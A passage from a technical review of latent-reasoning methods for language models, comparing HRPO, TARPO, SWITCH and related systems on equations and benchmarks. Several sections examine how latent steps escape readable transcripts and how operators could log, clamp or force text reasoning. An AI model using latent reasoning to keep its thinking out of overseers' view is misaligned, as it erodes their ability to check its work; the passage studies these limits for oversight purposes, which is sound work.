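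Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy*, question whether models that take images should use entropy to decide when to switch. They argue that entropy doesn't separate uncertainty about what is in the picture from uncertainty about the next logical step. When they adapted SwiReasoning to such models, its results were unstable and sometimes worse than those of text reasoning. Their method compares the model's average attention to image tokens with its average attention to text tokens. The model switches to latent reasoning when this ratio is at least as high as it was at the start of the current block. Their argument could explain mixed results on images, but not the conflict between ThinkRouter and SeLaR, which appears on text-only benchmarks.

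### An experiment that would decide it

A fair test would vary the input separately at confident and uncertain steps. The table shows which combinations the two studies covered with Qwen3-8B, using averages for the two AIME exams and GPQA Diamond.

| Confident steps | Uncertain steps | Xu and colleagues | Fu and Luo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | Sampled token | 69.13% | 68.32% |
| Likeliest token | Sampled token | Not tested | Not tested |
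| Soft embedding | Sampled token | 80.50% | Not tested |
| Sampled token | Soft embedding | Not tested | 62.53% |
| Soft embedding | Soft embedding | 74.31% | 64.75% |

The two studies agree that sampled tokens work better than soft embeddings at uncertain steps. The advantage was 6.2 points when the confident steps used soft embeddings (80.50% against 74.31%) and 5.8 points when they used sampled tokens (68.32% against 62.53%). The AIME scores in Fu and Luo's tests seem to come from single runs, so this agreement is suggestive at best.

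The most useful missing test is the second row, which has no latent steps. If it scored as well as ThinkRouter, that would suggest the soft embeddings add nothing. A sixth combination, with sampled tokens at confident steps and SeLaR's push at uncertain ones, would test whether a modified mixture can beat a sampled token. All six would need the same model, problems, stopping rule and definition of uncertainty, with thresholds chosen on separate problems. A random control should use the same share of latent steps as the rule it is compared with. These tests would not show which rule works better for models trained to reason in vectors. A trained router could learn from its results whether to use latent steps when the model is confident or when it is uncertain. The section on TARPO describes a comparison of such a router with a fixed threshold.

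### Reading a latent step as a sign of doubt

Whether a latent step means the model was uncertain depends on the switching rule. SeLaR uses latent steps when the model is uncertain, while ThinkRouter usually uses them when it is confident. In DyLaR, even a step like B, with 95% of the probability on one token, is latent. An overseer therefore needs to know the rule and its threshold, and should preferably store the probabilities too. Even then, finding the uncertain steps wouldn't reliably locate errors, because in Xu and colleagues' measurements wrong answers usually had a smaller share of uncertain steps than correct answers did.

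The direction of the rule also affects how much a reader can trust the transcript. ThinkRouter uses text at uncertain steps, so when the model chooses between "but" and "then", the log contains the token it received. At latent steps the software records the most likely token, which is close to the real input. SeLaR's software records a randomly sampled token at latent steps and feeds the model a different input. For distribution A, the log would contain the first token half the time, even though the push has cut that token's weight in the input to 3%.

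An operator who wants a readable record of the model's uncertain choices has a reason to prefer ThinkRouter's rule, even if the opposite rule were equally accurate. In ThinkRouter, SeLaR and DyLaR, raising the threshold makes the model do more of its reasoning in text.

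## HRPO: a learned gate that blends text and latent input

*Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced hybrid reasoning policy optimization (HRPO), which combines text and latent reasoning at every reasoning step, whereas the systems described so far use one or the other. The model samples a token, and its next input blends that token's embedding with a latent vector in proportions set by a trained gate.

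While the model reasons, HRPO always blends text and latent input, so there is no decision to switch between them. Blending starts with the first token of the response and continues until the model produces the delimiter "####", which marks the start of the answer. The model writes the answer as ordinary text.

### The gate equations

Yue and colleagues call the latent part a projected hidden state. It is a soft embedding ẽ, computed from the next-token probabilities p at a temperature τ, which HRPO then rescales:

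s = ẽ / ‖p‖, where ‖p‖ = √(Σ p[v]²)

An average of many different embeddings tends to be a short vector, and dividing by ‖p‖ offsets this. If e is the embedding of the sampled token, the next input is

next input = a·e + √(1 − a²)·i·s

with

r = σ(W_r·e + b_r)

i = σ(W_i·e + b_i)

a = exp(−c·softplus(Λ)·r)

Every vector here has one value per embedding dimension, and the gate works on each dimension separately. The parts are as follows:

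- **a** is the weight on the sampled token. At a = 1, the latent part disappears and the input is ordinary text.
- **Λ** is a trained vector that sets a baseline for a in each dimension, whatever the token. The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), keeps the result positive, so a stays between 0 and 1.
- **c** is a constant, fixed at 8.
- **r** adjusts the baseline to the sampled token. The function σ keeps it between 0 and 1, and a lower r brings a closer to 1.
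- **i** also lies between 0 and 1 and scales down the latent part.
- **W_r, b_r, W_i and b_i** are trained weights that compute r and i from the token's embedding.

Consider distribution A from the first section, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its soft embedding is (0.3, 0.3) and ‖p‖ is 0.62, so s is about (0.49, 0.49). Suppose the model samples the third token, whose embedding is (−1, 0), and i is 0.5. In the first dimension, the token's value is −1 and the latent value is 0.49:

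| a | √(1 − a²) | Token part | Latent part | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | −0.99 | 0.03 | −0.96 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.15 | −0.65 |

At the lower gate value, the latent part moves the input noticeably towards the tokens the model didn't sample. The latent weight, √(1 − a²), also rises quickly as a falls from 1, reaching 0.14 at a = 0.99.

When the model is confident, blending changes the input little. With distribution B, s is about (0.98, 0.03), almost the same as the most likely token's embedding, (1, 0). If that token is chosen and a = 0.8, the first dimension of the blend is 1.09, so the model receives nearly the same embedding, slightly lengthened.

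The gate's values, a and i, depend only on the sampled token and the trained weights. The token "but" therefore gets the same values wherever it appears, regardless of how uncertain the model was when it sampled the token. The entropy rules instead respond to the model's state at each step. In HRPO, only s responds to that state, though training could still teach the gate to give more latent input to tokens that tend to occur when the model is uncertain.

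### Why training starts close to text

Yue and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, in several ways. When they fed the raw hidden state back as the next input, the model produced nonsense. Every answer earned zero reward, so reinforcement learning couldn't improve the model. Feeding back s alone worked about as well as HRPO for the first few hundred steps, but then the reward collapsed and recovered only slowly. They attribute this to noise from irrelevant tokens.

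HRPO avoids both problems by starting with a close to 1, so the model initially behaves much as it did before training. Λ is initialized randomly so that exp(−c·softplus(Λ)) falls between r_min and 0.999. Yue and colleagues tried r_min values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. The initial gate weights are small, so r should start near 0.5, which makes a roughly the square root of that exponential. With r_min = 0.95, a starts between about 0.975 and 0.9995, and √(1 − a²) between about 0.22 and 0.03. Since i also starts near 0.5, the latent part's weight is about half of √(1 − a²).

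### Reinforcement learning through sampled tokens

*Dropout-GRPO* (2026) attributes GRPO's failure on Coconut-style models to the lack of randomness in their latent steps, and uses dropout to vary them. This raised a Coconut model's GSM8K accuracy from 27.29% to 29.01%.

HRPO needs no added noise because it samples a token at every step. The text so far and the model's weights determine the latent vector, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Sampling produces different responses, and training makes the tokens in the successful ones more likely. The gate affects the probabilities of later tokens, so the same training signal can adjust the gate's weights.

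The training data contain questions and final answers, but not the written solutions that Coconut's curriculum requires. For each question, the model generates four or eight responses. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct, and 0 if the answer is wrong or the response repeats the "####" delimiter. The delimiter penalty discourages the model from ending its reasoning too early. As in GRPO, each response's advantage is its reward relative to the group. The paper's formula subtracts the group's maximum instead of its mean, but this is evidently a misprint, because no response could then have a positive advantage.

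HRPO uses each response for a single update and then discards it. The latent vectors depend on the model's weights, so after an update the same tokens would come with different vectors. Unlike GRPO, HRPO doesn't use a ratio between new and old token probabilities. A penalty also keeps the model close to its original version. When the software computes this penalty, it gives the original version only the tokens.

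### Results

Yue and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The knowledge tasks were five question-answering datasets, and each question came with three retrieved Wikipedia passages. The other five benchmarks covered mathematics and science: GSM8K, MATH, MATH-500, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and ARC-Challenge. One of the baselines was PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that trains a second model to estimate future rewards.

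The table shows average scores. The last row, from the paper's tests of r_min, gives the range of averages when all five datasets use the same r_min value.

| Method | Knowledge, 1.5B | Knowledge, 3B | Maths and science, 1.5B | Maths and science, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.0% | 21.7% | 43.3% | 46.1% |
| Retrieved passages, no reinforcement learning | 25.4% | 29.1% | – | – |
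| PPO | 30.7% | 35.1% | 60.0% | 68.2% |
| GRPO | 26.1% | 36.7% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| HRPO, main result | 33.7% | 38.0% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| HRPO, single r_min | 32.4–32.9% | 37.4–37.7% | 60.8–61.4% | 69.1–69.6% |

In the main results, HRPO beat both PPO and GRPO in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But each HRPO score equals the best result from three r_min values on that dataset, and the paper reports no similar search for PPO or GRPO. With a single r_min, HRPO's advantage over the better baseline shrinks to between 0 and 0.7 points in mathematics and science, but remains about 2 points on the knowledge tasks for the smaller model. In a later rerun reported in *TARPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the average mathematics scores of HRPO and GRPO were within half a point of each other.

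HRPO's advantage over other latent methods is much larger. With the 1.5B model, it scored 72.0% on GSM8K, compared with 65.8% for CODI and 31.5% for Coconut. On MATH it scored 51.8%, compared with 41.9% for CODI. But GRPO scored 71.1% on GSM8K and 50.2% on MATH using ordinary text, so most of HRPO's advantage over CODI seems to come from reinforcement learning.

### The growing latent share

During training on the knowledge tasks, Yue and colleagues tracked the average of √(1 − a²), which they call the hidden ratio. It rose steadily in every run, even as the learning rate fell towards the end. They present this as the model gradually taking in more latent information.

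Weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, may have caused part of the rise. Yue and colleagues used a larger weight decay partly to encourage the gate to admit more latent input. They say that smaller positive values of Λ raise the hidden ratio, whereas in their printed formula larger values do. Weight decay still raises the ratio under that formula, because Λ starts out negative and moving it towards zero increases it. For example, a dimension with a = 0.99 and r = 0.5 has a Λ of about −6.0. At their settings, 1,000 steps at the full learning rate would move Λ to about −5.4 through weight decay alone, raising the hidden ratio from 0.14 to 0.19. A rising ratio is therefore weak evidence that latent input helped the model. The ratio also omits i, so the latent part's actual weight could have grown more slowly, or even shrunk.

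The benchmark scores don't show that more latent input helps either. The averages for the three values of r_min differ by at most 0.6 points. Without repeated runs, that is too little to support Yue and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge tasks benefit from a lower r_min and that mathematics and science do best with either a high or a low one.

Under both GRPO and HRPO, responses grew longer early in training and then shorter. The later drop was larger with HRPO, especially at r_min = 0.95. Yue and colleagues suggest that the latent vectors carried enough context for the model to write less. The drop was smaller in the 3B model.

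Some responses also mixed English and Chinese. When asked for the sum of the proper divisors of 198, the model began in English, switched to Chinese after two sentences and correctly answered 270. Yue and colleagues interpret this mixing as a sign that latent representations can generalize across languages. They also found unusual tokens, such as "%n" in place of a line break, and say these patterns are rare in standard reasoning models. They don't report how often these patterns occurred with HRPO or GRPO, so it isn't clear how much the latent input contributed to them.

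### Reading the transcript

An HRPO transcript records the token sampled at every step, and that token's embedding is part of the model's input. In this respect the transcript is more faithful than SeLaR's log, where the recorded token may have almost no weight in the input. Yue and colleagues describe HRPO's reasoning as readable and interpretable, but the transcript leaves out s. If two versions of the model produced the same text up to some point, the unsampled tokens could still have had more weight in one than in the other.

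Several of the published examples show that the readable text doesn't always explain the answer. In one example, the model was asked which of two films had the director who died first, and it wrote that Miloš Forman died in 2012 and Lino Brocka in 1973. Both dates are wrong (they died in 2018 and 1991), but Brocka did die first, so the answer was right. In another, the model was asked for the value of (7⁻¹)⁻¹, drifted into remarks about teaching music and still reached the correct answer. In two of the published mistakes, the model gave its answer before its reasoning. Models that reason only in text can do all of these things too, so the examples don't show that the latent vectors supplied the missing reasoning.

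Wu and colleagues found that models mostly follow the dominant token in a mixture. That may not apply to HRPO, because it trains the model on its blends, which gives the model a chance to learn to use the smaller component.

### Logging and clamping the gate

HRPO has no switch to log within the reasoning, and any cut-off for calling a step "latent" would be arbitrary. An operator can still log the gate values, or calculate them afterwards. Since a and i depend only on the token, one pass through the vocabulary would give a complete table of which tokens let in the most latent input. That table would be the same for every problem, so it couldn't show where the model was uncertain in a particular response.

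An operator with the prompt, the sampled tokens, the weights and the temperature could also recover each latent vector s, apart from small numerical differences, by replaying the response step by step. Because s is built from next-token probabilities, the operator could list the tokens that contributed most to it. This list would show which alternatives the model received at each step, but not how it used them.

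Clamping is also simple in principle, since setting a to 1 at every step removes the latent part and leaves ordinary text generation. A milder control would keep a at 0.99 or above, which limits the latent weight to at most 0.14. Yue and colleagues report no test of either on a trained model. Their comparison of r_min values changes only where training starts, so it doesn't show the effect of clamping a after training.

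Evidence from other systems is mixed. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on soft embeddings with added noise, and got the best results when the trained models reasoned in ordinary text. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) blends the soft embedding with the most likely token's embedding in a fixed proportion, which resembles a clamped gate, and a latent share of zero worked best in most cases. But in *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), ignoring the latent tokens when the model answered questions lowered performance by 9.1% for a 3B model and 6.5% for an 8B one. Latent tokens have their own positions in that system, whereas HRPO would still have a sampled token at every step if its gate were clamped.

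A direct test would run the same trained HRPO model on the same problems, once with its learned gate and once with *a* set to 1. If accuracy held, operators could use the model as an ordinary text reasoner. A large drop would show that the model depended on the latent input, though part of the drop might come from giving the model inputs unlike those it trained on.

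## TARPO: a router that chooses the medium at every token

HRPO's gate blends text and latent input at every step. TARPO, short for token-wise latent-explicit reasoning via action-routing policy optimization, instead either writes a token or takes one latent step. A small component called the router makes this choice, and it learns from the same reward as the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Soft Thinking, released TARPO in June 2026. SwiReasoning and ThinkRouter use opposite rules for whether uncertainty should lead to text or to latent reasoning, but TARPO's router is given no rule for this.

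### The router

The router is a single linear layer that reads the last layer's hidden state h and gives two probabilities:

(ρ_hard, ρ_soft) = softmax(W_r·h + b_r)

"Hard" means a text step and "soft" a latent one. W_r has one row and b_r one number for each option, so the router has only a few thousand trained values in models of this size. During training, the router samples its choice from the two probabilities. After a hard choice, the model samples a token as usual. After a soft choice, the next input is a soft embedding of the 30 most likely tokens. The router runs only during reasoning, and the answer is always text.

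With two options, only the difference between their scores matters, so the equation reduces to

ρ_hard = σ(w·h + b)

where w is the difference between the two rows of W_r, b is the difference between the two biases and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The router therefore responds to one direction in the space of hidden states. That direction might partly track uncertainty, or it might track something else, such as whether the model is in the middle of an equation. HRPO's gate values depend only on the sampled token, whereas TARPO's router acts before the model samples a token and can use the whole context.

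### Starting close to text

Zhang and colleagues set the bias so that the model initially writes text at most steps. If the hidden state contributes nothing, b = 2.2 gives ρ_hard = 1/(1 + e^−2.2), or about 90%, and b = 4.6 gives about 99%. A 300-step response would then contain about 30 latent steps with b = 2.2 and about three with b = 4.6. The 3B model started at 2.2, and the 1.5B and 7B models started at 4.6.

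A high bias protects a model that has never received soft embeddings, but it also gives the router fewer latent steps to learn from.

### One reward for the model and the router

TARPO uses GRPO's group-relative advantage, A. The loss for one response of T steps is

L = L_tok + λ·L_act + β·L_KL

L_tok = −(1/T)·Σ A·log π(token), summed over the text steps

L_act = −(1/T)·Σ A·log ρ(choice), summed over all steps

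Here π(token) is the probability of the sampled token, ρ(choice) is the probability of the router's choice, and λ and β weight the second and third terms. The third term is a penalty described below. Training averages L over the group.

L_tok skips latent steps because a soft embedding has no sampling probability. L_act still includes these steps by using the probability of choosing to take them. Training therefore makes both the tokens and the routing choices in correct responses more likely, and those in wrong responses less likely. It doesn't need written solutions or labels for which steps should be latent.

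Suppose the router gives latent reasoning a probability of 0.1 at some step. When the response is correct, the update pushes the router towards the option it picked, with a strength of 0.9 if it picked latent reasoning and 0.1 if it picked text. The router picks text nine times as often, so the pushes cancel on average if both options lead to correct answers equally often. The router shifts consistently towards one option only if that option leads to correct answers more often.

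However, the signal is noisy because every step in a response receives the same advantage. A latent step that made no difference gets as much credit as one that made the answer correct, and any single step among several hundred rarely decides the outcome.

The soft embedding is still deterministic, so TARPO tries different places for latent steps but never a different mixture at the same step. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding noise to the mixtures.

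### The penalty on the router

The penalty has two parts at each step:

ρ_hard·KL(π‖π_ref) + α·KL(ρ‖ρ_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first part keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original model, and it weakens wherever the router favours latent reasoning. The second part keeps the router close to a reference, presumably its starting state. The main experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.005.

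The second part treats the two directions very differently. This table shows its size, before multiplication by β, if the router moves from its starting bias to a fixed habit:

| Starting bias | Always text | Half text, half latent | Always latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 1.62 | 4.61 |

The penalty therefore does much more to keep the router using text than to keep it using latent reasoning. The higher bias also increases the penalty for moving towards latent reasoning.

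When Zhang and colleagues removed the router's penalty by setting α to 0, entropy and response length became less stable in several runs, and the share of latent steps during training depended on the starting bias. They say the penalty keeps the router from collapsing early into a degenerate routing pattern. The penalty had little effect on accuracy. For the 3B model with a starting bias of 2.2, it raised average accuracy from 60.3% to 60.9% on the four mathematics benchmarks other than OlympiadBench. With a bias of 4.6, the average over all five benchmarks was 53.3% with or without the penalty.

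### Accuracy against GRPO and HRPO

In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K or MATH and tested them on GSM8K, MATH, MATH-500, AMC23 (40 competition problems) and OlympiadBench. They sampled 32 responses to each question. The table gives the average share of correct responses, followed by the share of questions with at least one correct response.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
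|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no training | 31.45% / 74.41% | 48.89% / 80.59% | 56.12% / 83.43% |
| All latent, no training | 28.08% / 35.73% | 50.81% / 54.36% | 56.15% / 64.98% |
| Entropy rule, no training | 27.94% / 67.72% | 48.96% / 78.83% | 52.83% / 80.13% |
| GRPO | 41.73% / 77.39% | 53.10% / 81.65% | 62.49% / 82.90% |
| HRPO | 42.16% / 76.51% | 53.20% / 81.55% | 62.42% / 82.28% |
| TARPO | 42.36% / 78.31% | 53.61% / 82.80% | 62.92% / 84.50% |

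Averaged over the three models, TARPO beat GRPO by 0.52 points and HRPO by 0.37 with one attempt. With 32 attempts, the margins were 1.22 and 1.76 points. Most of the improvement over the untrained models comes from reinforcement learning on ordinary text. GRPO, which uses only ordinary text, improved the 1.5B model by 10.3 points.

The paper's 95% confidence intervals are wide compared with these gains. For the 7B model on MATH-500, the interval is 66.8% to 73.7% for TARPO and 66.4% to 73.3% for GRPO. On AMC23, the intervals extend about 9 to 12 points either way. The published standard deviations imply a margin of about 2.5 points either way for TARPO's five-benchmark average at 7B, nearly six times its gain over GRPO. The published intervals therefore don't establish that the average gains differ from zero. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, since both methods answered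 the same questions, but the paper doesn't report one.

The clearest gap is on MATH at 1.5B, where TARPO scored 49.71% and GRPO 47.82% on 5,000 problems. The standard error of that difference is at most about 0.8 points, so the choice of problems probably doesn't explain it. But this is one of 15 comparisons with GRPO, and the standard error doesn't cover variation between training runs.

TARPO's gains also depend on its starting bias, which Zhang and colleagues chose after comparing scores on the same benchmarks used for the main results. With the other bias, the 3B model averaged 53.26%, just 0.06 points above HRPO, and the 7B model averaged 62.45%, slightly below GRPO. The 1.5B model fell below GRPO on all four benchmarks other than OlympiadBench. For what appears to be the same 1.5B setup, the bias comparison lists 69.96% on GSM8K and 23.98% on AMC23, while the main results list 70.76%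 and 25.47%. The lower scores would bring TARPO's 1.5B average to 41.90%, below HRPO's.

The 32-attempt results matter more to the paper's argument, because a router that explores should produce more varied solutions. Much of the average gain over GRPO comes from AMC23, where each problem is worth 2.5 points. TARPO solved one more AMC23 problem than GRPO at 1.5B, one more at 3B and three more at 7B, and these five account for about two-thirds of the gain. At 7B, the average gain on the other four benchmarks was only 0.12 points. With majority voting, which takes the most common answer from the 32 responses, TARPO at 3B tied with GRPO on AMC23 and scored slightly lower on the other four benchmarks.

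With one attempt, TARPO's gains over GRPO were somewhat larger on Llama 3.1 8B: 1.27 points on GSM8K, 1.88 on MATH-500 and 1.41 on AMC23. The intervals for the two methods overlap heavily on MATH-500 and AMC23, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as well separated. On MATH-500, they are 42.4% to 49.2% for GRPO and 44.2% to 51.1% for TARPO.

The strongest argument for TARPO may be that its responses are shorter. A 3B model trained with TARPO on another set of mathematics problems averaged 338 steps on science and programming questions, compared with 412 for GRPO and 407 for HRPO. A latent step takes up one position, as a token does, so the saving comes from the model finishing sooner. It also scored 4.8 points higher than GRPO on HumanEval, but the benchmark has 164 problems and the intervals overlap.

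### The fixed entropy rule

For the entropy rule in the table, Zhang and colleagues used a soft embedding whenever entropy exceeded 0.5 nats. Applied without any training, the rule lowered average accuracy from 31.45% to 27.94% at 1.5B and from 56.12% to 52.83% at 7B, while the 3B average hardly changed. The losses came mainly from competition mathematics. At 7B, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 54.0% on MATH but stayed at about 88% on GSM8K.

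Shi and colleagues reported gains of about two points with SwiReasoning, which also uses latent reasoning when entropy is high. The results could conflict because SwiReasoning uses a relative threshold and stays in text for at least 512 tokens, while the fixed rule can switch at every step. Shorter minimum stays lowered SwiReasoning's average accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B, but even with a 64-token minimum it was still slightly more accurate than ordinary text reasoning. Frequent switching may therefore explain only part of the fixed rule's harm.

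The models differ too. Shi and colleagues used models trained for long reasoning, which write thousands of tokens and often check their work. This gives them room to correct a mistake caused by a muddled input. The Qwen2.5 models usually write a few hundred tokens, and their limit on MATH was 1,024, enough for SwiReasoning to return to latent mode at most once. Neither paper tests this explanation, and it doesn't account for the 3B model, which also writes short responses but lost nothing. The real difference between the two kinds of model may also be smaller than it looks, because Fu and Luo's rerun cast doubt on SwiReasoning's gains.

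Zhang and colleagues also applied the fixed rule to models already trained with GRPO on ordinary text, which gives the closest comparison between a learned router and a threshold:

| Method | 1.5B, one attempt | 1.5B, 32 attempts | 3B, one attempt | 3B, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, text | 41.73% | 77.39% | 53.10% | 81.65% |
| GRPO, entropy rule | 41.23% | 73.67% | 53.21% | 78.69% |
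| GRPO, all latent | 40.48% | 40.98% | 53.22% | 54.07% |
| TARPO | 42.36% | 78.31% | 53.61% | 82.80% |

With one attempt, TARPO beat the entropy rule by 1.1 points on the 1.5B model and 0.4 on the 3B model. With 32 attempts, it led by more than 4 points on both. The entropy rule replaces sampled tokens with a deterministic mixture at the points where sampling would have made the attempts differ, so repeated attempts become more alike. In the extreme case, where all reasoning is latent, 31 more attempts add less than a point.

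This comparison doesn't isolate the router's effect. TARPO's model received soft embeddings throughout training, while the GRPO models did not receive them until the test. A fairer experiment would train a model with the fixed rule, or replace the router in a finished TARPO model with an entropy threshold. A random router with the same share of latent steps would also be a useful control.

### Where the latent steps fell in one solution

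Zhang and colleagues examine the router's choices in a single MATH-500 problem. The GRPO model omitted a factor of 3, writing 2(x − 5) = 4, and got the wrong answer. TARPO wrote 2(x − 5) = 4·3 and solved the problem. The GRPO model's entropy was highest at words and phrases such as "will" and "Now we need", whereas TARPO's router was most likely to choose latent reasoning at equations and operators.

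In this example, the router behaved more like ThinkRouter than SwiReasoning, since it seems to have avoided latent steps where a text model is least certain. That would also help explain why TARPO keeps its variety over 32 attempts. But the two sets of highlights come from different models, and one problem isn't enough to establish a general pattern. The example also doesn't show that the latent steps saved the factor of 3, because the two models were trained differently and might have differed on this problem anyway.

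If the pattern did hold generally, the transcript would be least reliable for the mathematics, the most important part of the solution. A reader would see the ordinary words that the model actually received, but only placeholders for the mathematics, because the published transcript shows a single token in place of the mixture at each latent step. If the mixture at one step were 55% "4" and 45% "12", a transcript showing "4" would suggest a commitment that the model never made. If one token held 99% of the weight, the placeholder would be almost exact. Like HRPO, TARPO could learn in training to use the less likely tokens in the mixture too.

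*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes VITAL, a later system that uses the opposite arrangement. Its gate also reads the hidden state at every step. The gate is first trained on labelled examples, which come from a separate model that scores the importance of each token in a written solution. The top 20% of tokens in each reasoning step stay as text, and a single latent step replaces each run of other tokens by feeding the hidden state back. GRPO then trains the model and the gate together. It multiplies the gate's probability by the token's probability for a text step, and uses the gate's probability alone for a latent step. The written tokens are disproportionately numbers, and most of the connecting words disappear.

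The choice of tokens made some difference to accuracy. On four arithmetic benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 65.4% when VITAL wrote the most important tokens, 64.1% with random ones and 62.1% with the least important ones. Full written solutions averaged 71.3%. These were single runs, and the gap between important and random tokens on GSM8K was only about 17 of 1,319 problems. A reader can check the intermediate numbers in VITAL's transcript, but Zhou and colleagues warn that showing only a few tokens may make the model's behaviour less transparent than writing out the full reasoning would.

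### What an operator can log and set

TARPO makes a definite choice between text and latent reasoning at every step, so an operator can log the complete sequence of choices. The log can also include the router's probability at each step, which distinguishes a latent step chosen at 95% from one chosen at 10%. For latent steps, the log should include the 30 tokens in the mixture and their weights, because the placeholder doesn't show how close the alternatives were. It should also record entropy separately, because the router's probability doesn't measure the model's uncertainty about the next token.

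An operator also has to decide whether the router samples its choices or always takes the more likely option. The software supports both, and the paper doesn't specify which one produced the main results. The difference could be large, because a step with a 30% probability of latent reasoning is latent three times in ten with sampling and never when the router takes the more likely option. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) describes a router that always takes the more likely option outside training, for reproducibility. With sampling, an operator needs the recorded choices as well as the tokens to replay a response.

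Changing the bias b after training is a simple way to control how often the model uses text. Adding 2.2 to b multiplies the odds of text by about nine at every step, and a very large value makes the model write everything as text. An operator could also force text only at certain steps, such as those inside an equation. Zhang and colleagues report no test of these changes on a trained model, so it is unknown how much they would reduce accuracy. They did compare biases of 2.2 and 4.6, but they set them before training, so the model could adapt.

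## SWITCH: the model writes a token to enter latent reasoning

In SWITCH, released in June 2026, the model enters latent reasoning by writing a boundary token, whereas TARPO uses a separate router to choose between text and latent reasoning. A second boundary token ends the latent span. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* introduced SWITCH and describes a version built on Qwen3-8B. Both SWITCH and Coconut use hidden-state recurrence for their latent steps, but Coconut's software inserts the boundary tokens at fixed points. SWITCH samples the opening token like any other token, so GRPO can train the model's choice of when to enter latent reasoning.

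### Three phases of training

Phase 1 teaches the model where to place the boundary tokens. The developers took solutions from OpenR1-Math, a collection of worked math problems, and measured the base model's entropy at each token. They wrapped each run of high-entropy tokens in the two boundary tokens and fine-tuned the model on the result. At this point the spans still contain ordinary words. The entropy criterion comes from SwiReasoning, but SWITCH uses it only to label training data and doesn't check entropy after training.

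Phase 2 replaces the words inside the spans with latent steps. Coconut's curriculum works through a solution from the beginning, one written step at a time. SWITCH converts every span at once and lengthens them all at each stage. If a span had |S| tokens, the number of latent steps in it at stage k is

2·min(k, |S|, 8)

A span of five tokens gets two latent steps at stage 1, six at stage 3 and ten from stage 5 onwards, so a short span can get more latent steps than it had tokens. The loss covers the boundary tokens and the remaining text, but not the predictions at latent positions. The developers also tried converting one span at a time and found this substantially worse, though they give no figures. They suggest that the model could achieve a low loss without computing anything in latent mode because most of the response was still ordinary text.

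Phase 3 trains the model with GRPO, using five responses per question. The model runs its latent steps the same way in training as at inference. As in HRPO, the latent vectors are deterministic, so the updates use only the probabilities of text tokens, including the boundary tokens.

SWITCH's algorithm runs the latent steps with gradients switched off, so reinforcement learning trains the model's choice of when to enter latent reasoning and the text it writes afterwards. The latent vectors change only as a side effect, because both modes share the same weights. The developers acknowledge the missing gradients among the paper's limitations, but in the abstract they write that gradients pass through the latent computation.

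### What the reward pays for

The reward is a weighted sum of three terms, with an optional fourth:

- **Correctness:** +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.
- **Format:** +1 if the boundary tokens form proper pairs and −1 if they don't.
- **Latent use:** +1 for a right answer that used a latent span.
- **Brevity (optional):** a bonus for right answers that used a latent span. It is zero at 2,000 visible tokens and rises to its maximum at 800.

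The paper defines the latent-use term in two ways. In the main text, the term is 1 or 0. In the appendix, it equals the correctness score if the response used a span and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer with a span gets −1.

If a latent span has no effect on accuracy, the first version still always encourages the model to open one, while the second does so only on problems the model will probably solve. On a problem the model solves eight times in ten, opening a span earns an average of 0.8 under the first version and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under the second. On a problem it solves three times in ten, the averages are 0.3 and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Under either version, the model can earn the reward even if the span didn't help.

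The developers say that correctness dominates the total, but the only weight they give is 0.1 for brevity.

### Accuracy compared with text

The developers retrained several earlier methods on the same base model and data. One of them, CoLaR, uses an extra output layer to predict compressed embeddings of reasoning steps. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of visible tokens in brackets.

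| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 11.3% (14) | 28.4% (12) |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | 80.6% (2,079) | 88.6% (1,819) |
| Coconut | 46.6% (10) | 76.1% (10) |
| CODI | 48.3% (10) | 76.4% (10) |
| CoLaR | 53.6% (12) | 78.5% (11) |
| SWITCH before reinforcement learning | 66.7% (1,433) | 80.2% (1,249) |
| SWITCH after reinforcement learning | 79.3% (1,721) | 89.2% (1,608) |

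SWITCH beat CoLaR, the best earlier latent method, by 25.7 points on MATH-500. However, the earlier methods write little more than the answer, while SWITCH writes more than 1,700 tokens. Text fine-tuning is a closer comparison. On MATH-500, it was 1.3 points more accurate than SWITCH, but SWITCH wrote 17% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, it was 0.6 points less accurate, and SWITCH wrote 12% fewer tokens.

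Even this comparison favours SWITCH, because the text model had no reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't include a text model trained with the same GRPO procedure, which would be the proper control. Both fine-tuned models also seem weaker than the model they started from. In Shi and colleagues' tests of SwiReasoning, Qwen3-8B reached at least 90% on MATH-500 with ordinary text, although its solutions were longer.

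SWITCH's responses are shorter mainly because the model writes less text, since there are too few latent steps to account directly for much of the saving in tokens. Among responses that used latent reasoning, correct ones averaged 1,197 visible tokens and 7.4 latent steps, and wrong ones averaged 1,805 and 5.6. Less than 1% of the steps were latent in both groups.

### Two runs behind the headline figures

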